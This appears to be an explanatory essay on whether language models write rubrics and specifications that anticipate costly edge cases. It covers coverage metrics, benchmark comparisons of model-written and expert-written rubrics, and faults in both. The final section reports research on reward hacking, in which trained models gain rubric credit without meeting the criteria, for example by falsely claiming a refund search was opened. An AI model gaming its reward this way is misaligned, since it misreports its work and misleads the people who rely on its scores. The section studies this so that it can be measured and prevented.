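# Can language models write specifications that anticipate the edge cases that matter?

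## What makes an edge case matter, and how is coverage measured?

A specification is a text that sets out in advance what counts as correct, good or permitted, such as a marking scheme, a building code, a set of house rules or a lease. People now ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to draft these texts. A long draft can still contain nothing useful about the unusual cases where a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. To judge whether models foresee those cases, we first need to know which cases deserve a clause and how to tell whether a draft covers them.

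Research on model-written specifications deals mainly with four kinds, which differ in who applies them. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for grading an answer, and the grader is increasingly another language model. A policy is a set of written rules on how an organisation or an AI system must act, such as a shop's refund rules or a platform's rules on what users may post. Clerks and chatbots apply policies. A software requirement states what a program must do, and programmers build from it. A contract states what each party to a deal owes the other. Courts read contracts, sometimes years after signing.

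### From criteria to a reward

Rubrics are convenient to study because they consist of separate criteria that a researcher can count. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output, each of which a grader can check independently and reproducibly. A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as a warning about a drug interaction, while an absence criterion penalises an error or an unwanted feature, such as an invented citation.

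A judge model is a language model that grades answers, with or without a rubric. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, gives the judge each criterion in a separate call so that its verdict on one does not influence its verdict on the next, so grading one answer with N judges and M criteria takes N × M calls. The researchers used two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to grade three AI research assistants on 65 questions with 931 criteria in total, which took 5,586 verdicts. The judges agreed 78.5 per cent of the time. Their kappa was 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Grading with more criteria therefore costs more money, and some of the added verdicts will be wrong.

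The verdicts can also train a model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned them into a training signal with a simple formula:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

In their experiments, GPT-4o and o3-mini, both since replaced, were shown a reference answer to each question and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, a judge model scored them, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring answers more likely. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls had a weight of 0.9, which an answer earned by avoiding the mistake described. Other rubrics give errors a negative weight. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, experts wrote the rubrics and chose whole-number weights from −10 to 10, excluding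 zero. When some weights are negative, the score is usually the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights and limited to between 0 and 1.

Suppose a shop grades replies to customers who never received a parcel that the carrier marked as delivered. Reply A is warm but refuses a refund because the tracking record shows a delivery. Reply B is curt but opens a search with the carrier, which is what the shop wants.

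| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a search with the carrier | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Gives contact details for further questions | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Thanks the customer for waiting | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Signs off with a name | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Does not accuse the customer of lying | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Reward | 3.2 in all | 2.2 ÷ 3.2 = 0.69 | 1.9 ÷ 3.2 = 0.59 |

The reply with the wrong decision wins, even though the rubric is complete and gives the decision the largest weight, because points for other criteria can make up for it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same effect in medical rubrics, where a reminder to stay hydrated can earn as many points as the right decision on how urgently a patient needs care. One repair is a gate like the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which gives zero to an answer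 that fails any essential criterion. Reply A would then drop to zero and Reply B would keep its 0.59. The gate only works if the rubric's author foresaw the essential criterion and labelled it correctly.

### What a clause is worth

The missing parcel is an edge case, meaning a situation at or beyond the boundary of what the author had in mind, where the ordinary rule gives no answer, an unclear one or a wrong one. Boilerplate is standard wording that would fit almost any task or deal and rarely changes a verdict. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) includes two medical criteria that show the difference. One requires guidance on the dose of a named painkiller for a user who weighs 50 kilograms. The other requires all relevant clinical facts, which leaves the judge to work out what those facts are. Generic wording also makes a poor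 training signal. Gunjal and colleagues found that a model trained on one fixed list for every question, with items such as concision and correct information, did worse than a model trained on criteria written for each question.

No author can provide for every edge case, and most of them do not deserve a clause. What a clause is worth over a year comes to roughly this:

value = (number of cases × share to which the clause applies × loss it prevents each time) − cost of reading it − cost of misapplying it

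A hypothetical shop handles 100,000 orders a year. Its refund policy opens with a clause requiring staff to treat every customer with respect. This clause applies to every order but changes no refund decision, so it prevents no loss, and its value is slightly below zero because somebody has to read it. A later clause covers parcels marked delivered but never received, which account for 1 order in 1,000, or 100 a year. Without this clause, staff would follow the tracking record and refuse the refund, and each refusal would cost the shop 200 dollars in bank disputes and lost business. The clause is therefore worth 100 × 200 = 20,000 dollars a year before costs.

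The cost figures here are also invented. If reading a clause costs one cent per order, each clause costs 1,000 dollars a year. If staff also wrongly apply the parcel clause to 50 orders, at 60 dollars each, that costs another 3,000 dollars. The parcel clause still earns 16,000 dollars, and the courtesy clause loses 1,000. At 200 dollars a mistake, a clause has to prevent at least five mistakes a year, or one in every 20,000 orders, to cover the cost of reading it. A case that turns up once in a million orders has an expected loss of 20 dollars a year, well below that cost. But if the same case costs 50,000 dollars, say because a returned battery catches fire in the post, the expected loss is 5,000 dollars a year and the clause belongs in the policy. An edge case matters when it is likely enough and costly enough that providing for it improves decisions.

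The value of a clause depends on what would have happened without it. If experienced staff already handle three in four missing parcels sensibly, the clause prevents 25 mistakes instead of 100 and is worth 5,000 dollars before costs. Shavell (2006) models the same trade-off in contracts. Each added term raises the cost of writing, and the court's interpretation of the contract binds the parties. They choose between a specific term, a broad term and a gap with that interpretation in mind. Leaving a gap can be sensible if whoever fills it has good judgement.

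Broad wording shifts work from the drafter to the people who interpret and apply it. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, argued that precise rules typically take more work to create, while open standards take more work for people to interpret and for a court to apply. "Refund where fair" takes a second to write, but a shop's staff may then have to work out what it means a hundred times a year when parcels go missing. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats how finely a rule should distinguish between cases as a separate choice, with its own burdens of formulation and application. Language models make writing a clause almost effortless, but they don't reduce the work of reading it or the harm from misapplying it, which fall on people other than the drafter. Automated readers also misapply criteria. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, found that judge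 models in wide use at the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5, struggled to apply single criteria correctly in hard cases.

Few authors know how often their edge cases occur or how much harm each one does, so in practice they look for signs that a case matters. Disagreement among experts is one that is easy to find. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends including boundary cases among a rubric's examples, especially those on which experts at first disagreed. Automatic checks can help detect boilerplate. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates and refines rubrics, removes criteria that an evasive or weak answer can also satisfy. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) mixes generic statements about quality with the rubric's own criteria and tests whether the real criteria score clearly higher for relevance.

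A test for idle clauses can go wrong if it runs on a sample of ordinary cases. If 1 in 1,000 parcels goes missing, a random sample of 200 orders has an 82 per cent chance of containing no missing parcel. On such a sample, neither the 20,000-dollar clause nor the courtesy clause changes any decisions, so an editor who relies on the test will cut both.

### Counting matches with an expert

Coverage is the share of the relevant cases or requirements that a specification provides for. Measuring it directly requires a complete list of them. Formal analysis can supply that list for some small, precisely defined tasks, but for most documents nobody has one. Researchers usually have an expert write a specification for the same task instead, then count how much of it appears in the model's version.

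*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,147 pairs of answers with a human-written rubric for each pair, gives formulas for comparing a model's criteria with an expert's. M is the number of expert criteria, and H is the number of those matched by at least one model criterion. K is the number of model criteria, and U is the number of those that match no expert criterion.

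rubric recall = H ÷ M

unmatched rate = U ÷ K

precision = 1 − unmatched rate

F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. It is closer to the lower of the two, so high recall alone cannot make up for poor precision. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched rate the "hallucination rate", which is a harsher name than the formula justifies.

Suppose the shop's most experienced manager writes five criteria for grading refund decisions, and a model writes twelve. The sums in the middle column are invented and appear in neither rubric.

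| The expert's criterion | Worth per year, in dollars | Does a model criterion match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept returns within 30 days | 4,000 | yes, two do |
| Ask for a photograph of damaged goods | 3,000 | yes |
| Pass refunds above 500 dollars to a manager | 2,000 | yes |
| Open a carrier search for parcels marked delivered but never received | 20,000 | no |
| Refuse refunds on opened software | 1,000 | no |

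The model matched three of the five expert criteria, so rubric recall is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60. Four of its twelve criteria match an expert criterion, so precision is 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33 and the unmatched rate is 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67. F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.33 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.43.

Preference accuracy compares verdicts rather than wording. People mark which of two answers they prefer, and a judge model then compares the same two answers using the rubric.

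preference accuracy = pairs in which the judge picks the answer people preferred ÷ all pairs

A judge that guesses will score about 50 per cent.

### What the numbers leave out

Recall and F1 depend on what counts as a match. Zhang and colleagues use a strict rule, under which two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. A language model applied the rule, and human experts agreed with it 79 per cent of the time on a sample of 200 criteria. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) score how similar two criteria are and set a threshold for a match, so the number of criteria counted as missed depends on the threshold. Skalnes and colleagues had three models from 2026 write rubrics for 105 medical questions and compared them with physicians' rubrics. F1 was around 0.5 under a loose definition of similarity, but as low as 0.1 when a match required one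 criterion to logically entail the other. F1 scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same matching rule.

Their own method is to edit an answer until it satisfies, or fails, every criterion in one rubric, then count how many criteria in the other rubric change with it, which requires no matching. Edits that made an answer worse carried over to the other rubric far more reliably than edits that improved it. The similarity scores do not show this difference.

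Recall also rises with length. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write criteria for four document-review tasks from company takeovers and similar deals, where the experts' rubrics held 58 to 73 criteria. The model's full pools, of 336 to 478 criteria per task, reached a recall of 0.876. Because these pools were too long to grade with, the researchers ranked each one automatically and kept the top 60 criteria. Recall fell to 0.349. Picking 60 criteria from the same pools with the expert's list in view still gave a recall of 0.876, so the model had written most of what the experts wanted, but the automatic ranking had left much of it out. The ranking favoured criteria that recurred in similar words across the pool, and Karkehabadi and colleagues point out that a rare but important requirement can rank low on such a measure. This is a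 particular problem for edge cases. The unmatched rate gives some protection against padding, since it rises when an author adds boilerplate.

The unmatched rate also penalizes good additions as much as bad ones. Suppose seven of the model's eight unmatched criteria in the refund example concern tone and clarity, while the eighth has the shop refund a gift to whoever paid for it, a rule the manager forgot. The unmatched rate counts all eight the same. Real reference lists can easily omit good criteria too. For RubricBench, two annotators each wrote a rubric from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer merged the two, keeping only criteria that had consensus and dropping any that seemed subjective or inessential. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six items. The reviewer may well have dropped a sound criterion that only one annotator thought of, and if a model writes that criterion,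 it counts as unmatched.

An expert's list is a useful reference, but it is not ground truth. For *PRBench*, independent experts reviewed finished rubrics and agreed with their colleagues on the validity of the criteria 93.9 per cent of the time. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the list is complete, which is what matters for edge cases. More surprisingly, Skalnes and colleagues found that physicians' rubrics scored physicians' own answers above deliberately poor ones only about 60 per cent of the time. The figure alone isn't enough to tell whether the fault lies with the rubrics, the physicians' answers or the poor answers, which were not always very poor.

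Preference accuracy tests what a rubric is for, but it mixes the rubric's faults with the judge's. A judge may misread a good criterion, or it may reach the right verdict by its own taste when both answers satisfy every item in the rubric. To separate the rubric's effect from the judge's, researchers can give human and model judges both human-written and model-written rubrics. Zhang and colleagues did this on 100 pairs and found that people using a model's rubric did worse than a model using a human-written one.

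A score also applies only to the draft that was graded, because a model may cover an edge case in one draft and omit it from the next. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three rubrics for each programming task from the same instructions. The rubrics were similar in length and, on average, about equally good at telling working code from broken code. But on individual tasks, switching rubrics changed the score of a piece of code about four times as much as having the judge grade it again with the same rubric.

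The largest omission in these measures is that none accounts for how often a case occurs or how much loss a mistake causes, both of which matter in the value formula. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which covers financial research, each expert criterion counts equally towards coverage, as it does in H ÷ M. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* weights criteria by the importance of the objectives they serve, but a panel of five expert personas sets the weights without counting cases or estimating loss. Preference accuracy counts each pair of answers equally. A random sample of 1,147 refund cases would include about one missing parcel, so the 20,000-dollar clause could change the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. RubricBench deliberately includes many hard pairs, which gives difficult cases more weight, but how much more depends on its filtering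 rather than on how often such cases occur in practice.

In the refund example, the model's rubric has a recall of 0.60 and covers 9,000 of the 30,000 dollars at stake, or 30 per cent. If it had included the parcel criterion but not the one about refunds above 500 dollars, its recall would still be 0.60, but it would have covered 90 per cent of the money.

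## What do model-written rubrics leave out that experts include?

The refund figures were invented, but Zhang and colleagues measured the same kind of shortfall on real prompts in March 2026. Their benchmark, RubricBench, has 1,147 pairs of answers taken from existing collections of people's preferences, covering chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety. Nine annotators, some practitioners and some doctoral candidates in computer science or related fields, wrote the expert rubrics.

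### The same judge with different rubrics

Each judge model compared the pairs under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself from the prompt, and with the expert's rubric. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in preference accuracy comes from the rubric.

| Judge model | No rubric, % | Its own rubric, % | Expert's rubric, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
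| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Judges scored 2 to 19 points higher when they wrote their own rubric first, and another 22 to 28 points higher when an expert's rubric replaced it. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge, scored 13 points higher with an expert's rubric than Gemini 3 Pro did with its own. Most of the stronger judges gained only two or three points from writing a rubric, perhaps because they mostly listed what they would have checked anyway.

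The 100-pair test with human judges suggests that the fault lies mainly in the rubrics themselves rather than in how models apply them. People picked the preferred answer 92 per cent of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61 per cent with Gemini's. With the same rubrics, Gemini picked it 83 and 54 per cent of the time. Changing the rubric made three to four times as much difference as changing the judge.

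Matching the criteria one by one gives a similar result. With five published methods of prompting a model to write a rubric, the rubrics included 26 to 54 per cent of the experts' criteria, and 54 to 76 per cent of the model's criteria matched none of the experts'. Three of the methods produced 13 to 15 criteria per prompt, compared with the experts' usual four to six, and still missed about half of the experts' criteria. CheckEval, which included the largest share of the experts' criteria, starts from broad criteria that people have chosen. RubricRAG goes further and retrieves experts' rubrics for similar questions as examples.

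Extra computation did not help. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics per prompt instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57 per cent. Extra rounds of revision changed each model's accuracy by no more than about a point. Yet Gemini 3 Flash reached 75 per cent with two criteria picked at random from the expert's list, far more than it reached with any number of its own.

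### Requirements that the prompt does not state

The results by type of prompt give a better idea of what is missing. These are the figures for DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote its rubrics with a method called OpenRubric:

| Type of prompt | No rubric, % | Its own rubric, % | Expert's rubric, % | Expert's lead over its own, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 32.3 | 62.9 | 71.0 | 8 |
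| Chat | 26.5 | 61.3 | 79.7 | 18 |
| Science and mathematics | 56.0 | 55.6 | 89.2 | 34 |
| Coding | 46.9 | 58.7 | 92.6 | 34 |
| Safety | 33.8 | 31.3 | 95.0 | 64 |

Expert-written rubrics have the smallest lead over model-written ones on instruction following, where prompts tend to state their requirements, such as a word count or a format, and a model can turn each one into a criterion. The lead is largest on safety, where the right answer is often a refusal that the prompt doesn't ask for. Gemini 3 Flash also has a smaller gap on instruction following (11 points) than on safety (66 points). In science and mathematics, DeepSeek was equally accurate with its own rubric and with no rubric, but its accuracy fell to 47.2 per cent with CheckEval.

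In one safety prompt, the user asks for a detailed, fetishistic description of a real singer's body. The expert's criteria call for a short, respectful refusal. The model's rubric has criteria for sensory detail and for following the requested story, but none for whether to write the story at all. A judge that applies this rubric faithfully will reward an answer that complies and fail a refusal.

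GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 were already right on only about a third of the safety pairs without any rubric, so the rubrics they wrote did not cause this collapse but mostly failed to repair an existing weakness. Two models trained as judges scored 60 and 64 per cent on these pairs without a rubric. Only about 80 of the 1,147 pairs concern safety. This part of the gap may be fairly easy to close, because one standing criterion on when to refuse would apply to many prompts. Other omissions are specific to a single request, so no standing rule would fix them.

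### Two requests with a hidden problem

In one such case, a user asks for generic Java code that converts any query in SQL, the standard database language, into a query for MongoDB, a database that works differently. The user wants the code to handle "all the cases", which is not realistic. The expert's rubric requires the answer to acknowledge this, list which queries it supports and which it leaves out, and implement the supported ones. The model's rubric requires the code to handle all cases, and to use specific software libraries and a design pattern that the user didn't mention.

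One answer presents a partial converter as a complete one. The other explains that full conversion isn't feasible and proposes a converter for a defined subset. The expert's rubric favours the second, honest answer, but the model's rubric favours the first. This is an edge case because the usual rule of doing what the user asks leads to the wrong verdict.

The choice may be closer than it looks. Zhang and colleagues describe two answers to what seems to be the same request in a list of errors made by judges. One would not compile, and the other compiles but has only comments where the conversion should be. If these are the same two answers, the main point in the second one's favour is its honesty about scope.

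The other case is a prompt that reads, in full, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The expert's three criteria are that the answer should point out that key figures are missing, avoid calculating from guessed ones, and ask the user for them. One answer only contains a request for the rate, while the other assumes 3 per cent and calculates a total. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic under whatever assumptions the answer makes, so the answer with the guessed rate passes and the one requesting the rate fails.

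The expert is right that a lone figure based on an unexplained 3 per cent return could mislead somebody badly, and the model's rubric has no criterion that would catch this. Over 30 years, compounded yearly, a single deposit of 120,000 grows to about 162,000 at 1 per cent, 291,000 at 3 per cent and 519,000 at 5 per cent. If the user means to save 120,000 every year, the deposits alone come to 3.6 million.

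An answer could also reasonably give the totals at three rates, state its assumptions and then ask which rate applies. Many users would find that more useful than the question alone, especially if they don't know what rate to expect. But that answer would fail the expert's criterion against calculating from guessed figures. A better criterion would penalise an answer only for presenting a total without stating its assumptions. The expert's rubric covers an edge case that the model's omits, but its rule is stricter than necessary.

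### How far to trust the gap

Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs. A pair could qualify because its prompt combined several requirements, because the comparison depended on flaws in reasoning, or because the answer people rejected looked better on the surface. The rejected answer might be at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. A judge that favors long, tidy answers will do worse than chance on such pairs, as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 did. Their unaided scores are therefore weak evidence of how they would do on ordinary pairs.

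The selection can't explain the whole gap between rubrics, because the judge evaluates the same misleading pairs with either rubric. But it does affect the size of the gap. If only one ordinary pair in ten were as tricky as those in RubricBench, and both rubrics worked equally well on the other nine, the 27-point gap would shrink to 2.7 points overall. How much that matters depends on how serious errors on the tricky pairs are.

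A second concern is that the same research team chose the pairs, set the rules for writing the expert rubrics and compared those rubrics with the models'. The 85 per cent is not circular, because the preferences come from the original collections. But the concern does apply to recall, which uses the team's own rubrics as the standard. Those rubrics also received more work than the models'. Two annotators drafted each one and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, and the team then spot-checked safety and reasoning rubrics and tested rubrics on other answers. A model usually had one attempt and no chance to test its rubric.

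*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) describes a more careful way to compare the two kinds of rubric. Each annotator writes at least three criteria before seeing a model's answer or the automated rubric, grades the answer with them, and only then compares the two rubrics. This order prevents the automated rubric from influencing the human one, although annotators may still favour their own work.

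*Rubricon*, by an independent team, confirms that RubricBench is hard for model-written rubrics. The team had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics per prompt, pick the best and revise it twice, testing it on sample answers from a strong and a weak model. Among pairs whose scores clearly differed, the preferred answer scored higher in only 59.8 per cent. The other methods in the same test scored between 52 and 59 per cent. The team did not run the experts' rubrics through the same process, so the result supports the low score for model-written rubrics but does not confirm how far they fall behind the experts'.

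*Rubricon* compared how model-written and expert-written rubrics ranked the same eight answers on four other benchmarks. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, was 0.36 for the models' first drafts and 0.43 after two rounds of revision. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from flaws in the expert rubrics. The paper left out one set of chemistry tasks because the expert criteria were vague or hedged and inconsistent about how much numerical precision they required.

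### Faults in human rubrics

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) appeared a month after RubricBench, used a different method, and was less flattering to human authors. Three experts read rubrics from five sources, two human-written and three model-generated, and described what was wrong with them until they had a stable list of eight faults. The table gives the share of rubrics with each fault.

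| Fault | What it means | Human-written, % | Model-written, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Relies on words such as "clear" without saying what would count | 52.6 | 86.7 |
| Bundled | Puts several requirements into one criterion, with no partial credit | 26.3 | 60.0 |
| Ungrounded | Asks for a factual check without giving the answer or limits for the check | 42.1 | 46.7 |
| Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | 63.2 | 20.0 |
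| Missing criteria | Has no criterion for at least one expected requirement | 47.4 | 36.7 |
| Redundant | Counts the same requirement twice | 26.3 | 23.3 |
| Low signal | Gives good and bad answers similar scores | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| Hackable | Lets a poor answer easily get top marks | 0.0 | 13.3 |

On this evidence, people leave things out more often than models do, but the samples are small. The percentages in the human column all match whole numbers of rubrics out of 19, and those in the model column match whole numbers out of 30. If those are the sample sizes, missing criteria affect 9 of 19 human rubrics and 11 of 30 model ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in rigidity, 12 of 19 against 6 of 30, is harder to attribute to chance. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance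 is about 0.005.

The human and model-written rubrics also came from different sets of prompts. The human rubrics were for complicated instructions and research questions, while the model-written ones were for prompts from other collections that included coding and creative writing. A long research question has more requirements to miss, and a rubric counts as having the fault if it omits even one. The number of faults also only roughly indicates how much damage a rubric does. In two of the model-written collections, judges using rubrics with more faults disagreed with people more often, but the correlation was only 0.16.

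The results on missing criteria conflict less than they seem to. To find missing criteria, Qi and colleagues list what the prompt asks for or clearly expects, then check whether the rubric covers it. Models cover these requirements fairly well, as the instruction-following results in RubricBench suggest. RubricBench also gives weight to requirements that a careful person would infer from the situation, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly visitors. A model's rubric can cover nearly everything in the prompt and still miss requirements that follow from what makes the request unusual.

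### Which rubrics are too rigid?

The two studies contradict each other on strictness. Zhang and colleagues found that 13.7 per cent of the models' criteria were strict but unnecessary, compared with 8.4 per cent of the experts'. Qi and colleagues found that human rubrics were misaligned or rigid about three times as often as model-written ones. Several differences between the studies help explain this.

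The two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues had a language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, rate each criterion's rigidity from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning an inflexible demand about format, keywords or exact wording. The model rated how necessary each criterion was separately. The label in *RIFT* covers overly strict demands, but also rubrics that grade the wrong task or make false assumptions about the user. One example in the annotators' guide is a rubric for a haiku about winter that demands five academic citations. Human rubrics may have received the label for mistaken assumptions as much as for strictness. The three experts also agreed on this label less often than on any other, in 80 per cent of comparisons.

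Counting rigid rubrics instead of rigid criteria can also make experts look worse than models, even when a smaller share of their criteria is needlessly strict, because one such criterion is enough to mark a whole rubric as rigid. In RubricBench, 8.4 per cent of experts' criteria and 13.7 per cent of models' criteria are needlessly strict. If these occur independently at those rates, an expert rubric with 20 criteria would have an 83 per cent chance of containing at least one, compared with 52 per cent for a model rubric with five criteria.

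Vague criteria are also less likely to be too strict. Nearly nine in ten of the model-written rubrics in *RIFT* relied on subjective terms, and a criterion such as "the summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" is unlikely to rule out a good answer. In RubricBench, by contrast, a reviewer had removed inessential items from the experts' rubrics. At least one of the prompts given to the models began by asking for "hard constraints" and described them as non-negotiable, which encourages rigid criteria. Rigidity seems to depend heavily on the writer's instructions, and neither study shows that it is a fixed trait of people or models.

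### When the wording leaves the verdict open

In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote general rubrics of five to eight criteria for four kinds of text. Often 80 per cent or more of a model's distinct criteria matched a human one, far above the rates in RubricBench. But these criteria were broad headings such as coherence, relevance and fluency, which are easy to match, so a model can list the same headings as an expert without foreseeing any particular case.

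Siro and colleagues then had the models score texts using a rubric written by GPT-4o or Llama. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 are almost none. On everyday dialogue, agreement ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 with Llama's rubric and from 0.40 to 0.78 with GPT-4o's. On summaries of biomedical papers, it never exceeded 0.2 with either rubric, and for the use of terminology it was zero. The researchers suggest each model has its own "evaluation dialect", so the same word produces different scores from different models.

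Human-written criteria did not solve this problem. When the models scored biomedical summaries with the human rubric, their scores correlated with people's scores at 0.30 at best, so part of the problem was that the models didn't know enough to judge the summaries. All five models are now old, and newer ones may know enough to agree with people. If a criterion states the correct dose or the accepted term, the judge needs less of that knowledge, but whoever writes the criterion has to know the answer.

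Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, found that adding detail to a vague rubric can make grading worse. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of grading answers with older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The simplest gave the judge one rubric in one prompt. Others had a model rewrite the rubric, break it into a tree of weighted sub-criteria or tune the wording automatically. The model that rewrote the rubric was told to address edge cases with detailed examples.

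The single rubric was the most reliable method overall. Its advantage was clearest on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests and chatbot answers, which people had graded by how fully the chatbot complied. GPT-4.1's average error there was 10 per cent of the scale with the single rubric, 24 per cent with the tree of sub-criteria and 44 per cent with the rewritten rubric. On school essays, all three methods had average errors of 13 to 14 per cent.

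This is weaker evidence for simplicity than the report's title suggests. The plain rubrics for these tests used the benchmarks' own text, so the tests also compare human wording with a model's revision of it. And four of the five judges had almost exactly the same error with the rewritten HarmBench rubric, 43.6 or 43.7 per cent of the scale. If each judge had misread different borderline answers, their errors would probably have varied more. A single flaw in the new rubric, such as a confused scoring scale, seems a likelier cause. The test does show that telling a model to cover edge cases doesn't guarantee a better rubric, and that somebody should test the rewritten version against graded answers before using it.

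### Newer models

I found no replication of all three RubricBench conditions with models from the second half of 2026. The closest evidence is from November, when Karkehabadi and colleagues studied company takeovers and similar deals. A single call to GPT-5.6 Sol recovered an average of 78 per cent of the experts' criteria across three types of document review, with the lowest figure, 66 per cent, on governance reviews. That average is well above the best recall in RubricBench, but the task was different. The model had the source documents, and some of the experts' criteria checked for facts in them, such as a contract's total value of 43.2 million dollars. The matching rule was also looser, and the same model applied it without a human check.

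Generating more criteria along the same lines raised recall by at most 1.5 percentage points. Recall rose by 6 to 10 points each time the model got a new way to search the documents, such as going through the contract provisions one at a time or following one company's name across all the files. Repeated attempts from the same starting point tend to produce the same ideas, which may be why 32 samples were no better than 4 in RubricBench.

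*FinAutoRubric*, from September, reports good results in finance using GPT-5.6 Sol to write rubrics and Claude Opus 5 to review them. The rubrics tracked experts' scoring as closely as the best rival method and stated the expected value for more of the experts' criteria. Analysts at the company that built the system preferred its rubrics in a blind review. In one rubric, the reviewer removed a requirement that every figure come from a primary filing, because the question didn't ask for that. But experts wrote the guidance for every step, so the results do not show what a model would anticipate without help.

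On one of their development tasks, Karkehabadi and colleagues examined the 30 requirements that no kind of search had matched. Twenty-four involved specific figures, which a model can in principle find by reading more carefully. About a fifth depended on specialist knowledge that was not in the documents.

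## What happens when a system is trained against a model-written rubric?

Training tests a rubric more harshly than grading does. Grading applies the rubric to existing answers, but training also makes high-scoring answers more likely, so after hundreds of rounds the model has drifted towards whatever the rubric rewards, intended or not. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

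Suppose the shop trains a chatbot on its refund rubric. A reply can falsely say that the shop has opened a search with the carrier, and a judge that sees only the reply will give it the point. If 1 reply in 500 did this before training, it would barely affect the grades. But the false claim gets the same point as a real search, so training can make it common. Because the value of a clause depends on how often its case occurs, a training rubric may well need a criterion for a loophole that is too rare to include in a grading rubric.

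### A bad judge or a bad rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, measured this drift in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). Their rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), an automatically generated collection that covers about 110,000 prompts and averages over 30 criteria per medical prompt.

Some runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model, on about 12,500 medical prompts, and others trained it on 19,800 science prompts. Each subject had one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but had no influence on training. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92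 per cent of both.

The panel helps distinguish the training judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. If the panel applies the same rubric to the same answer and finds that it fails a criterion the training judge marked as met, the judge probably made a mistake. If the panel prefers the trained model's answers when it uses the rubric but prefers the untrained model's answers without it, the rubric leaves something out.

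### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

To track the first fault, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's answers every 25 training steps. They looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those the training judge marked as met now but not 25 steps earlier.

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

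If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 0.4. A criterion that even one panel model accepts does not count as exploited, so the estimate is conservative.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical prompts and from 63 to 75 per cent on science prompts. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent on medical prompts and between 19 and 28 per cent on science prompts, with no upward trend. When two larger models were trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, the rate rose much as it had for the small model.

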